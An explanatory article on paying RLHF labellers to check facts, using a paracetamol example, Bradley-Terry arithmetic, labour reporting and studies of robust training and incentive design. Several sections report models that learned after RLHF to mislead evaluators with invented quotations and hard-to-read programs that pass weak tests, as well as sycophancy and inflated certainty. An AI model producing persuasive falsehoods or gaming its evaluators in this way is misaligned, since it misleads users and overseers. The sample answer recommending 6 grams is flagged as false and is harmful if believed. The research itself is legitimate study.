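# Paying for truthful human feedback when false answers sound authoritative

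## How people's comparisons train a language model

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on people's opinions of their answers. A person reads a question and two answers and marks the one they think is better. A training procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many thousands of these choices to make the model more likely to produce the kind of answer people chose. People paid to make these comparisons are called labellers, or alternatively annotators, raters or crowd workers.

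A labeller comparing two answers can choose quickly by how they read, or take longer and check whether they are true. Either way, the company receives only the choice, and usually can't see how the labeller made it. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several ways of paying labellers to check, all of which depend on how a choice changes the model.

### One question, two answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) an adult can safely take in a day. Answer A gives the usual limit for a healthy adult, 4 grams in 24 hours. It adds that people with liver disease or a low body weight may need less and that many cold remedies contain the same drug, and it suggests asking a pharmacist. Answer B confidently gives a limit of 6 grams, claims in smooth prose that older guidance was too cautious, and cites a 2019 trial with 2,400 participants.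 Six grams a day can cause serious liver damage, and there was no such trial. Both answers are invented for this example, but the 4-gram limit is real.

Answer B contains hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. It also has more surface cues than answer A. A surface cue is a feature that a reader can see without checking any facts, such as fluency, length, a confident tone or something that looks like a citation. Answers A and B form a conflict pair, meaning that the less accurate answer has the stronger surface cues. The difference between a hasty labeller and a careful one affects the training data through conflict pairs, because on many other pairs the more accurate answer is also better written and both labellers will choose it.

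### From a mark to a trained model

RLHF starts with a model already trained to predict the next words in a very large body of text. The model reproduces the patterns in that text, including bad ones. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the rest of the process into four steps. First, labellers compare or rank answers. Second, if several labellers judge the same answers, the developers combine their judgments, for instance by majority. Third, the developers fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Fourth, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

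Developers train the reward model on preference labels, each of which records only which of two answers to the same prompt a labeller judged better. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative, so both may be wrong. Some interfaces let labellers record how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a plain choice before training. A labeller who spent ten minutes on the paracetamol question can then produce the same label as one who had a faint leaning after ten seconds.

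In the last step, the language model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. No person reads these answers. If the reward model has learned a habit of the labellers, good or bad, that habit now affects the scores on prompts no labeller saw. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

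OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early and unusually well-documented case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Applicants took a screening test, which partly measured how well they could spot harmful text. Those who passed received training and detailed written instructions, and could put questions to the researchers in a shared chat room. They first wrote example answers for the language model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Two contractors agreed on which answer in a pair was better 72.6% of the time.

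During training, the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when the aims conflicted, but for the final evaluations they asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The labels that shaped InstructGPT therefore didn't reflect truthfulness alone. Even so, the model became more truthful in one respect. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, it made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it started from. The example answers that labellers wrote may account for part of the gain. Labellers on these tasks could also check an answer easily against the source text, unlike a labeller who faces the paracetamol question.

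### The formula and its assumption

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B))).

If a reward model gives the accurate paracetamol answer a score of 0.5 and the false one 1.5, the difference r_A - r_B is -1. The model then predicts that labellers will choose the accurate answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(1)), or about 27% of the time, and the false one 73% of the time. Scores of 10.5 and 11.5 would give the same prediction because it depends only on the difference.

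To fit the scores, the developers work backwards from the choices to the scores that make those choices as probable as possible. If 73 of every 100 labels on pairs like this one favour the false answer, the best-fitting scores put the false answer ahead by the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. The reinforcement step then steers the language model towards answers of that type because they score higher.

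The formula takes no account of whether the answers are true or how the labeller chose between them. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that the scores are meaningful only if each label is a genuine draw from people's preferences between the two answers. They remark that developers have relied on this assumption widely and "unconsciously". For the scores to track accuracy on a question of fact, each label must also be a considered judgement of quality by someone who took the truth of the answers into account.

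Liu and colleagues propose a more realistic description, in which a labeller judges some comparisons carefully and picks at random in the others. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of careful labellers would choose the accurate paracetamol answer, and that labellers take care only half the time. The accurate answer then receives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70%, of the labels. The gap in scores shrinks from about 2.2 to about 0.85, but the accurate answer still scores higher, and with enough labels the developers can recover the correct order.

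Coin flips do less harm than choices based on surface cues, which a hasty labeller can still use on a conflict pair. If hasty labellers choose the polished answer nine times in ten, the same half-and-half mixture of careful and hasty labellers picks the accurate answer 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50%, of the time. With any less care, the false answer gets the higher score. Buying more such labels does not help, because the errors consistently favour the false answer. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but a rate alone does not show whether the errors cancel out.

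A labeller might choose answer B for several reasons. The labeller may know that A is right and report B anyway, which is a failure of honesty. Perhaps more often, the labeller didn't look up the dose (a lack of effort), or looked it up and misunderstood the source (a lack of ability). Some labellers may simply prefer a direct answer to a hedged one, which is a matter of taste, and not a mistake if the instructions asked only for a preference. Coyne argues that developers seldom make clear whether they want labellers to reproduce the developers' own judgements, supply evidence about some fact, or decide with some authority on behalf of the public. A question about a dose calls for evidence, so the labeller's knowledge matters. That knowledge may matter much less for judging the tone of a reply, but a single click on "better" combines both judgements.

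### Who compares answers in 2026

AI companies rarely recruit labellers themselves. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes middlemen, including Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, that find coders, lawyers, bankers and journalists for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each. Companies also collect comparisons from ordinary users, who are unpaid. ChatGPT, for example, has at times shown users two answers and asked which is better.

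Lambert describes how a company buys comparison data. The company agrees on a contract and a long instruction document with a vendor, which delivers the labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. A small contract costs around $500,000. The company can expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones because of poor quality.

*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese version of a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza for The Verge, describes the work from the worker's side. A former content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya, had a video interview with an AI system, then signed a contract with Mercor that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed checklists of what made an answer ideal. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". The project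 stopped two days after she started. On her next project, she rated chatbot conversations by criteria that included how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. In a passage that Longreads quotes, Dzieza writes that good earnings depend partly on each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics".

Pay for training AI models varies widely by expertise and platform. A civil rights attorney can get up to $400 an hour, a condensed-matter physicist $170 and a software engineer up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. Those rates come from recruiters' advertisements, and other platforms may offer far less for the same expertise. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks AI training platforms' job boards, the median advertised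 rate for medicine and nursing in the four weeks to 4 December 2026 ranged from $37 an hour on one platform to $180 on another. For work in English, the range was $12 to $160. Generalists are at the bottom of the pay scale, at $12.50 to $15.50 an hour in the United States, according to *AI model training needs are changing*, a summary of data from the hiring company HireArt.

Workers can take home even less because platforms do not pay for all of their time. Workers at Outlier told AlgorithmWatch for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* that training and meetings were mostly unpaid. Counting those hours, one worker in Portugal estimated earning about $4 an hour, and one in the United States estimated less than $5. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear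 evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among their working conditions.

Experts now do some of the work that generalists used to do, and some of it is automated. PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform, but that figure covers only one platform and doesn't measure the share of preference labels that come from experts. Automatic checks have replaced human judgments where a clear test exists. A computer can run code to see whether it works, and in mathematics, as Lambert explains, developers can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and record the correct one as preferred without a labeller. A financial analysis has no such test, so companies pay professionals to write criteria for good work, as Katya did. In other cases, a language model compares the answers. Many teams new to RLHF use this AI feedback because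 human data is expensive and slow to arrange.

The split of the total between people, AI judges and automatic checks is not public. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. Twelve of its questions concern how a company acquired its training data, including what instructions it gave the people who produced new data, how much it paid them and where they lived. The average score on those twelve was 31%. IBM answered all of them adequately, but Google scored 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI 0%. Outsiders who want to know how carefully labellers check a medical answer have to rely on experiments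 and on what workers tell journalists.

### Paying for effort that nobody sees

Economists' standard description of this kind of arrangement has a principal, who pays for the work and benefits from it, and an agent, who puts in the time and effort to do it. Liu and colleagues treat the company developing the model as the principal and the labeller as the agent. If there is a vendor between them, the company may be two steps away from the person who read the answers.

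Moral hazard arises when a principal cannot observe the effort it is paying for. Here that means checking effort, the time and attention a labeller spends finding out whether an answer's claims are true. For the paracetamol pair, this would mean looking up the maximum dose in a reliable source and searching for the 2019 trial. The company sees only the labeller's choice of A or B. Monitoring software may show that the page was open for six minutes, but a labeller can spend that time reading both answers closely without searching for the trial.

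The term does not imply that labellers mean to supply poor data. Liu and colleagues mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes, and expect people to save effort when nobody assesses their work. The company cannot simply pay for correct labels, because it would first have to know which of the two answers is right, and for most pairs it hired the labeller to find that out.

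## Why a polished false answer wins comparisons

A labeller who chooses the false paracetamol answer may not have looked up the dose, may have looked it up and still believed the invented trial, or may have known the truth and liked the false answer better. Higher pay might lead a labeller to do a search they would have skipped, but it doesn't give them medical knowledge, and it changes little for one who knows the truth but prefers the false answer. Researchers have run experiments relevant to each reason, though most mix two together.

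### Labellers who do not look

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the best evidence that tone affects judgements of fact. The researchers had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions, and used hidden instructions to vary the style. One instruction asked for answers written "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another for cautious, uncertain ones. Workers on Prolific then marked each of the 1,500 answers for seven kinds of error, including factual ones. Since a change of tone might also change how many errors an answer contained, the three researchers carefully marked a sample of 300 themselves.

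Crowd workers reported the fewest factual errors in assertive answers, where the researchers found about twice as many as in cautious ones. When the models had no instruction about style, the workers reported errors in 4.3% of answers and the researchers in 20.3%. The figures were 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious answers, and 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive ones. The researchers' sample works out at only about 60 answers per style, so their rates are rough, but sampling error can't explain the elevenfold gap between the two groups on assertive answers. Part of that gap may come from how the researchers combined the workers' marks. They took the most common verdict on each answer, so an error that only one worker in four noticed wasn't counted.

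The instructions told workers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Hosking and colleagues don't report how many did, but the pay suggests they had little time for it. Workers received £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median earnings were more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read two answers and make 14 decisions about errors.

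These workers were paying attention. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, the researchers included some that belonged to a different prompt, and workers rated these below the other answer more than 97% of the time. But a worker can pass that test without checking any facts. The workers also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, even though an answer on the wrong topic can be true. The researchers suspect that people's first impression of an answer affects their other judgements of it.

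A separate group scored the same 900 answers for overall quality, using their own criteria. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score most, while a factual error lowered it much less. Workers who had just gone through the list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely, so a checklist may direct some attention to accuracy. These workers also earned more, £0.60 per pair compared with £0.30 for those who gave only an overall score.

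People may rely more on appearances when the material is dense. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people assess several anonymised chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-written wrong answers. The rating forms also changed between rounds, so the extra work of checking may not be the only cause.

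The models that Hosking and colleagues tested date from 2023, but newer ones still add confidence that their sources lack. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models, among them versions of Gemini 3.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5, to reword scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports. Most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a statement as to lower it. In the medical material, the Claude model had made 20% of sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. The experiment doesn't establish that human labels taught the models to do this.

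### Labellers who look and cannot tell

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people who had an incentive to judge carefully. They hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to questions about long passages. For each question, a model chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. Evaluators could consult the passage for three minutes, and earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Another 10 people, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

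Each group judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. For the passages, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing two simple tests, because the evaluators tended to rely on simple tests. The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved outputs more often after it and made more mistakes in judging them.

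| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times. In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They were still trying, and used their full three minutes on the passages in both conditions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after the model's training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

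The evaluators' comments help explain the mistakes. When asked about open-access journals, the trained model invented quotations containing economic statistics, and one evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The untrained model also made things up, but its inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes contradicted themselves. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. These programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on the tests.

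It is hard to tell whether evaluators made these mistakes because they lacked time or because they lacked ability. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and a person needs roughly 15 minutes to read that much. With three minutes, even a conscientious evaluator could only search for relevant parts. Paying for more time might prevent only some of the mistakes.

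*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, has since cast doubt on a different part of the study, the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such persuasive wrong answers. They found that during training on the passages, the study's code cut off each text so early that in 86 to 88% of cases the model no longer had enough information to answer. The reward model saw none of the passage, so it could only reward arguments for how they sounded.

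They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with these problems fixed, using the newer model Llama 3.1 and letting it reason before it answered. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they put the missing-text problems back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since human evaluators often have limited information too, but the published paper doesn't mention this.

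Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, so the figures in the table still describe how 45 people coped with persuasive wrong outputs. But they are poor evidence of how often normal training leads to such outputs. The repeat also suggests how much access to the facts matters. A reward model that had access to the passage helped the model become more accurate, while one without it could score only how convincing the argument sounded, much like labellers who don't open the source.

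*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar side effect of RLHF in another setting. After training, more than 80% of the model's answers received the top rating of 5, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### Labellers who know and choose it anyway

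In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) told participants what was false, so they didn't need to check. The researchers ran four experiments with a total of 300 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk. Each person made five choices between two ChatGPT answers and received $0.50 for about three minutes' work.

In the first experiment, both answers had the same text. One version had the true statements underlined in bold and the false ones crossed out in grey, and the other had no markings. The 74 participants preferred the unmarked version in 60% of 370 choices. We can infer little from this about whether they liked falsehoods, because both versions contained the same ones. Participants said the markings helped with fact-checking but the plain text looked neater.

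The second experiment added a task after each choice. The other version disappeared, and participants had to say whether a sentence in the one they'd chosen was true, false or neither. A wrong reply meant a 30-second wait. Now 51% of 375 choices went to the unmarked version, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Even a small penalty for not knowing the truth may have made the markings more attractive.

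The other two experiments asked about recent events that ChatGPT had no information on. Participants chose between an answer that said so and one that gave false information, and the instructions explained the difference. They chose the false answer in 70% of 355 choices in one experiment and 68% of 400 in the other, which again included a follow-up question asking them to judge a sentence. Those who chose the false answer got this question right 85% of the time, so most of them could identify what was true.

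That may be weaker evidence of a taste for confident falsehood than it seems, because the alternative contained no information at all. Participants never had to choose between a falsehood and a useful true answer, as they would with the paracetamol pair. They also said they valued accuracy. In the last experiment, they rated the importance of providing only accurate information at 4.8 out of 5 on average, and that of providing information even if it is incorrect at 1.25. In the experiment with the 70% result, the paper's breakdown by gender reverses the numbers, with 247 choices for the admission of ignorance and 108 for the falsehood. The rest of the paper is consistent with the 70%, so the rows of that table are probably swapped.

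If these preferences are real, a company can't fix them by paying people to check. It could, however, ask labellers which answer is more accurate instead of which they'd rather receive. Labellers can reasonably dislike receiving "I don't know", but that doesn't justify rating it as less accurate.

### Why the errors do not cancel

As in the earlier half-and-half example, much depends on how labellers choose when they don't check. Suppose now that they check only 40% of their comparisons on conflict pairs, and choose the accurate answer in 90% of those. If they toss a coin for the rest, the accurate answer wins

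0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66%

of the comparisons. But if they pick the more polished answer 80% of the time when they don't check, it wins only

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer that wins a share p of comparisons scores ln(p/(1 - p)) higher than the other answer. With coin tosses, the accurate answer wins 66% of comparisons, so it leads by ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. With the preference for polish, it wins 48%, so its lead becomes ln(0.48/0.52), or about -0.08, and the reward model scores the false answer higher.

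The 80% is an assumption, since none of the experiments above measured it. But they do suggest that raters' mistakes tend to favor the polished false answer. Hosking and colleagues' workers missed more errors when the answer sounded confident, and in one condition Wen and colleagues' evaluators did worse than chance.

Collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of each answer's share, which helps only if the accurate answer has the larger share. If each label has a 66% chance of favouring the accurate answer, 100 labels give it a majority more than 99.9% of the time. If the chance is 48%, paying for more labels makes the company more certain of the wrong ranking. The accurate answer then gets a majority about 31% of the time with 100 labels, about 10% with 1,000, and about 0.003% with 10,000.

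The labellers don't have to coordinate for this to happen. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this point about another possible cause, stress on labellers. Independent errors centred on the right value tend to average out, but a persistent shift in one direction can survive even if every labeller works alone. Here, the shared cause is the text itself, because everyone who judges the paracetamol pair sees the same confident tone and citation.

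More careful checking can reverse the ranking. Let q be the share of comparisons that labellers check, a their accuracy when they check, and s the share of unchecked comparisons in which they choose the polished answer. When a + s is greater than 1, the accurate answer wins more than half the time if

q > (s - 0.5)/(a + s - 1).

If labellers who check are right 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and those who don't check pick the false answer 80% of the time (s = 0.8), labellers have to check at least 43% of conflict pairs, just above the 40% in the example. If those who don't check choose at random (s = 0.5), any amount of checking is enough. With s back at 0.8, if checking is hard and labellers who check are right only 70% of the time, they must check more than 60% of pairs. If they do no better than chance after checking, even checking every pair doesn't put the accurate answer ahead.

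### What the reward model learns from the rest of the data

A reward model learns features that explain many choices at once, rather than a separate score for every pair. Most of those choices may come from ordinary pairs, in which the more accurate answer is also the more polished. On those pairs, preferring polish leads hasty labellers to the right answer. With the numbers above, the accurate answer wins 84% of ordinary pairs (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8).

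Suppose a simple reward model adds a fixed number of points for accuracy and another for polish. In an ordinary pair, one answer is both more accurate and more polished, so the gap between the two scores is the sum of those amounts. In a conflict pair, one answer is more accurate and the other is more polished, so the gap is the difference between the amounts. Together, the two gaps determine how many points the model gives each feature.

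| | Unchecked labels are coin tosses | Unchecked labels favour polish 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer's share, ordinary pairs | 66% | 84% |
| Accurate answer's share, conflict pairs | 66% | 48% |
| Score for accuracy | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Score for polish | 0 | 0.87 |
| Wrong labels if one pair in ten is a conflict pair | 34% | 20% |

Random mistakes only weaken the reward for accuracy, whereas the preference for polish creates a second reward that is slightly larger than the one for accuracy. Yet the labels in the right-hand column contain far fewer mistakes overall, so a company that audited a random sample and compared only error rates would choose the dataset that teaches the model to prefer a polished falsehood. Collecting more ordinary pairs wouldn't help, because they can't show whether labellers were responding to accuracy or to polish.

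*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Agreement is also a surface cue. With unlimited labels and a reward model that can fit people's choices exactly, the reward model favours agreement on average if and only if the average log-odds, ln(p/(1 - p)) as above, favour it in comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one.

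Because the reward model averages log-odds rather than counting wins, a few comparisons in which nearly everyone recognises the error can outweigh many slight preferences for the wrong answer. In a set of ten comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction for one prompt, 55% of labellers might prefer the agreeing answer in nine, which contributes about 0.2 each, or 1.8 in total. If the mistake in the tenth is so obvious that 90% choose the correction, that comparison contributes -2.2. The total is about -0.4, so the reward model favours correction on average, even though agreement won nine of the ten comparisons.

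Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a response. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the ones they kept became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

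Training can turn a small gap in scores into a larger gap in behaviour. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give the accurate and the false answer, and β is 10. If the false answer's score is 0.08 higher, it becomes about 2.2 times as likely as the accurate one, so the model would give it 69% of the time. With coin tosses instead, the accurate answer's lead of 0.66 would almost eliminate the false one.

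### Training methods that allow for wrong labels

Several training methods take wrong labels into account, most of them as variants of DPO, the procedure that trains a model directly on labelled pairs. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) treats wrong labels as random flips. If labellers would choose an answer with probability p, and a fraction ε of labels then flips at random, the answer wins a share

(1 - ε)p + ε(1 - p)

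of the recorded comparisons. A developer who knows ε can work backwards to p. In the coin-toss example, ε is 0.3, because half of the 60% of labels that come from a coin match what a careful labeller would have chosen anyway. The correction turns the observed 66% back into (0.66 - 0.3)/(1 - 0.6), which is the 90% that careful labellers would have produced.

The correction fails when the unchecked labels favour polish. In that case, the flip rate is 7.5% on ordinary pairs and 52.5% on conflict pairs. If one pair in ten is a conflict pair, the average is 12%. Correcting conflict pairs with that average lowers the accurate answer's share from 48% to about 47%, which slightly increases the false answer's lead. A formula that assumes fewer than half of the labels are wrong always moves the result further towards the side that is already ahead.

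Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, object that a fixed rate is unrealistic because some comparisons are harder than others. Their method estimates a separate flip rate for each pair, and if the estimate exceeds one half, training pushes in the opposite direction from the label. In principle, conflict pairs need this reversal. But the method estimates the rate from features that stay the same if the two answers swap places, such as their average length and the size of the difference in length. It can learn from these features that labellers make more mistakes when one answer is much longer, but not that they make mistakes when the longer answer is the false one, so a conflict pair and an ordinary pair with the same difference in length look alike.

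Xu and colleagues also describe labelling as two steps. A labeller first forms a genuine preference, and then something corrupts the record of it. They attribute the corruption mainly to "external factors rather than inherent errors in human decisions". This explanation fits a distracted labeller who clicks the wrong button, but a labeller who never looked up the dose may have recorded exactly what they thought.

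Other methods give less weight to labels that seem unreliable. Some filter out labels that disagree with the model's predictions during training. If the model has already learned to favour polish, its predictions on conflict pairs will disagree more with the careful labels than with the others, and the filter may remove the careful ones first. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead allows for uncertainty about how many people prefer each answer, which makes training more cautious. This may reduce the harm from a 52% majority for the false answer, but it gives developers no reason to reverse the ranking.

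When several people label the same pair, developers can compare the labellers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each labeller's reliability and the correct labels together. The method starts by guessing the correct labels, works out how often each person agrees with them, gives more weight to the more reliable people, and repeats until the estimates settle. It then trains the model more strongly on pairs where reliable labellers agree. The calculation treats labellers' mistakes as independent given the correct label, but they aren't independent when the labellers all respond to the same citation.

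When unchecked labels are random, a majority vote of five labellers picks the accurate answer 78% of the time, compared with 66% for one labeller. When unchecked labels favour polish, the majority picks the accurate answer 46% of the time, compared with 48% for one labeller. Huang and colleagues' method can give more weight to people who are consistently careful, if there are any, because they should agree with the consensus a little more often on ordinary pairs. But their estimated reliability falls each time they vote against a polished falsehood that the others chose.

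If the accurate answer gets 48% of the votes, the labellers may rarely check, they may check diligently but believe an invented trial, or they may be well informed but dislike hedging. The votes on that pair are the same in each case. The developers need information from outside the votes to find out in which direction the labellers err, such as a set of conflict pairs to which they already know the right answers.

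## Why a labeller may decide not to check

"Truthful feedback" can mean that a labeller reports their own view honestly, that they worked to form that view, or that the view is correct. Any one of these can be true without the others, as possible responses to the paracetamol pair show.

| What the labeller does | Reports own view | Checks | Own view is correct | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the invented trial and marks B | Yes | No | No | B |
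| Likes the advice to ask a pharmacist and marks A | Yes | No | Yes | A |
| Looks up the dose, trusts a forum post with the wrong limit and marks B | Yes | Yes | No | B |
| Confirms the 4-gram limit but marks B, hoping for a blunter model | No | Yes | Yes | B |
| Believes the trial but marks A, guessing that the company likes caution | No | No | No | A |

The company therefore gets the right label from a labeller who guessed well or lied, and the wrong label from one who looked up the dose.

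Labellers also need to have a view before they can report it honestly. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that labels often come from people who had no view until the form asked for one. They cite decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which people answered the same political questions months apart and gave close to random answers. When surveys offer "I don't know" as an option, the pattern of answers changes sharply. Labelling forms may not offer it. For example, in *AlpacaFarm*, a study of how well language models can stand in for crowd workers, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) gave workers four choices, from "Response 1 is better" to "Response 2 is better", and asked them to avoid the two "slightly better" options where possible.

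In two sets of ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings concern values more than facts, and the researchers accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Consistency is also a poor test of whether a labeller checks, because someone who always picks the more polished answer will be consistent without checking.

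### Labellers who misreport on purpose

Some theoretical work on truthful feedback concerns labellers who misstate their views to gain more influence over the model. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose adjusting each labeller's influence according to their record. Labellers report how likely they think it is that one answer is better, and the company later learns from customers which one was. It then multiplies each labeller's weight by 1 minus a small constant, α, times the average squared gap between report and outcome. A labeller who is 70% sure does best to report 70%, which gives an expected squared gap of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for claiming certainty. Hao and Duan judge the method by its regret, the total squared error beyond that of the most accurate single labeller. Over T rounds, regret grows no faster than the square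 root of T, so the extra error per round shrinks towards zero. If the company instead uses the mean or median report, regret can grow in proportion to T, so the extra error per round may not shrink.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who want different things from the model. It calls a training method strategyproof if no labeller can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences. Under one existing method, a single strategic labeller can do almost unlimited damage by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody, including that labeller, cares about. But with k labellers, any strategyproof method can in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular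 voter or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by making extra assumptions about the data and the available models. Their method estimates each labeller's preferences separately and takes the median, which leaves little to gain from lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule in the limiting case where labellers can change only which answer they pick, not how strongly they seem to prefer it.

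These methods protect the company against labellers who hide a view, but they assume that the labeller has one. Someone who believes the invented trial and marks B has reported truthfully, so a strategyproof method gives them no reason to look up the dose. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) explains that economists distinguish between hidden information and hidden action. A labeller who misreports is hiding information, while one who skips the search is hiding their failure to check.

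Hao and Duan's weighting is a partial exception, because a labeller who wants influence can earn more of it by becoming better informed. But the company has to learn the right answer afterwards. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a later version for navigation apps, in which road sensors supply the answer, and notes that ordinary crowd work on sites such as Mechanical Turk has no equivalent. Many paid labellers may also not want influence. Katya, the contract worker in 凤凰网's article, didn't know what her project was for, so she could hardly have planned to steer the model.

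### When checking pays

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes labelling as a game in which the company first announces how it will pay, and the labeller then chooses how carefully to work. Economists use contract theory to work out the best payment rule, but a simple bonus is enough to show the labeller's problem.

Suppose the company pays a flat rate for every pair. It also audits a random share r of the labels, by comparing them with answers it knows to be right, and pays a bonus B for each audited label that is correct. A labeller who checks is right with probability a, and one who doesn't is right with probability u. Checking costs the labeller c, in lost earnings or in effort worth that much. The expected bonus on a pair is rBa with checking and rBu without, so checking pays only if

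rB(a - u) ≥ c.

The bonus therefore has to be at least c/(r(a - u)). This minimum depends on the improvement from checking, a - u, because a labeller earns the same bonus for a correct label whether or not they checked it.

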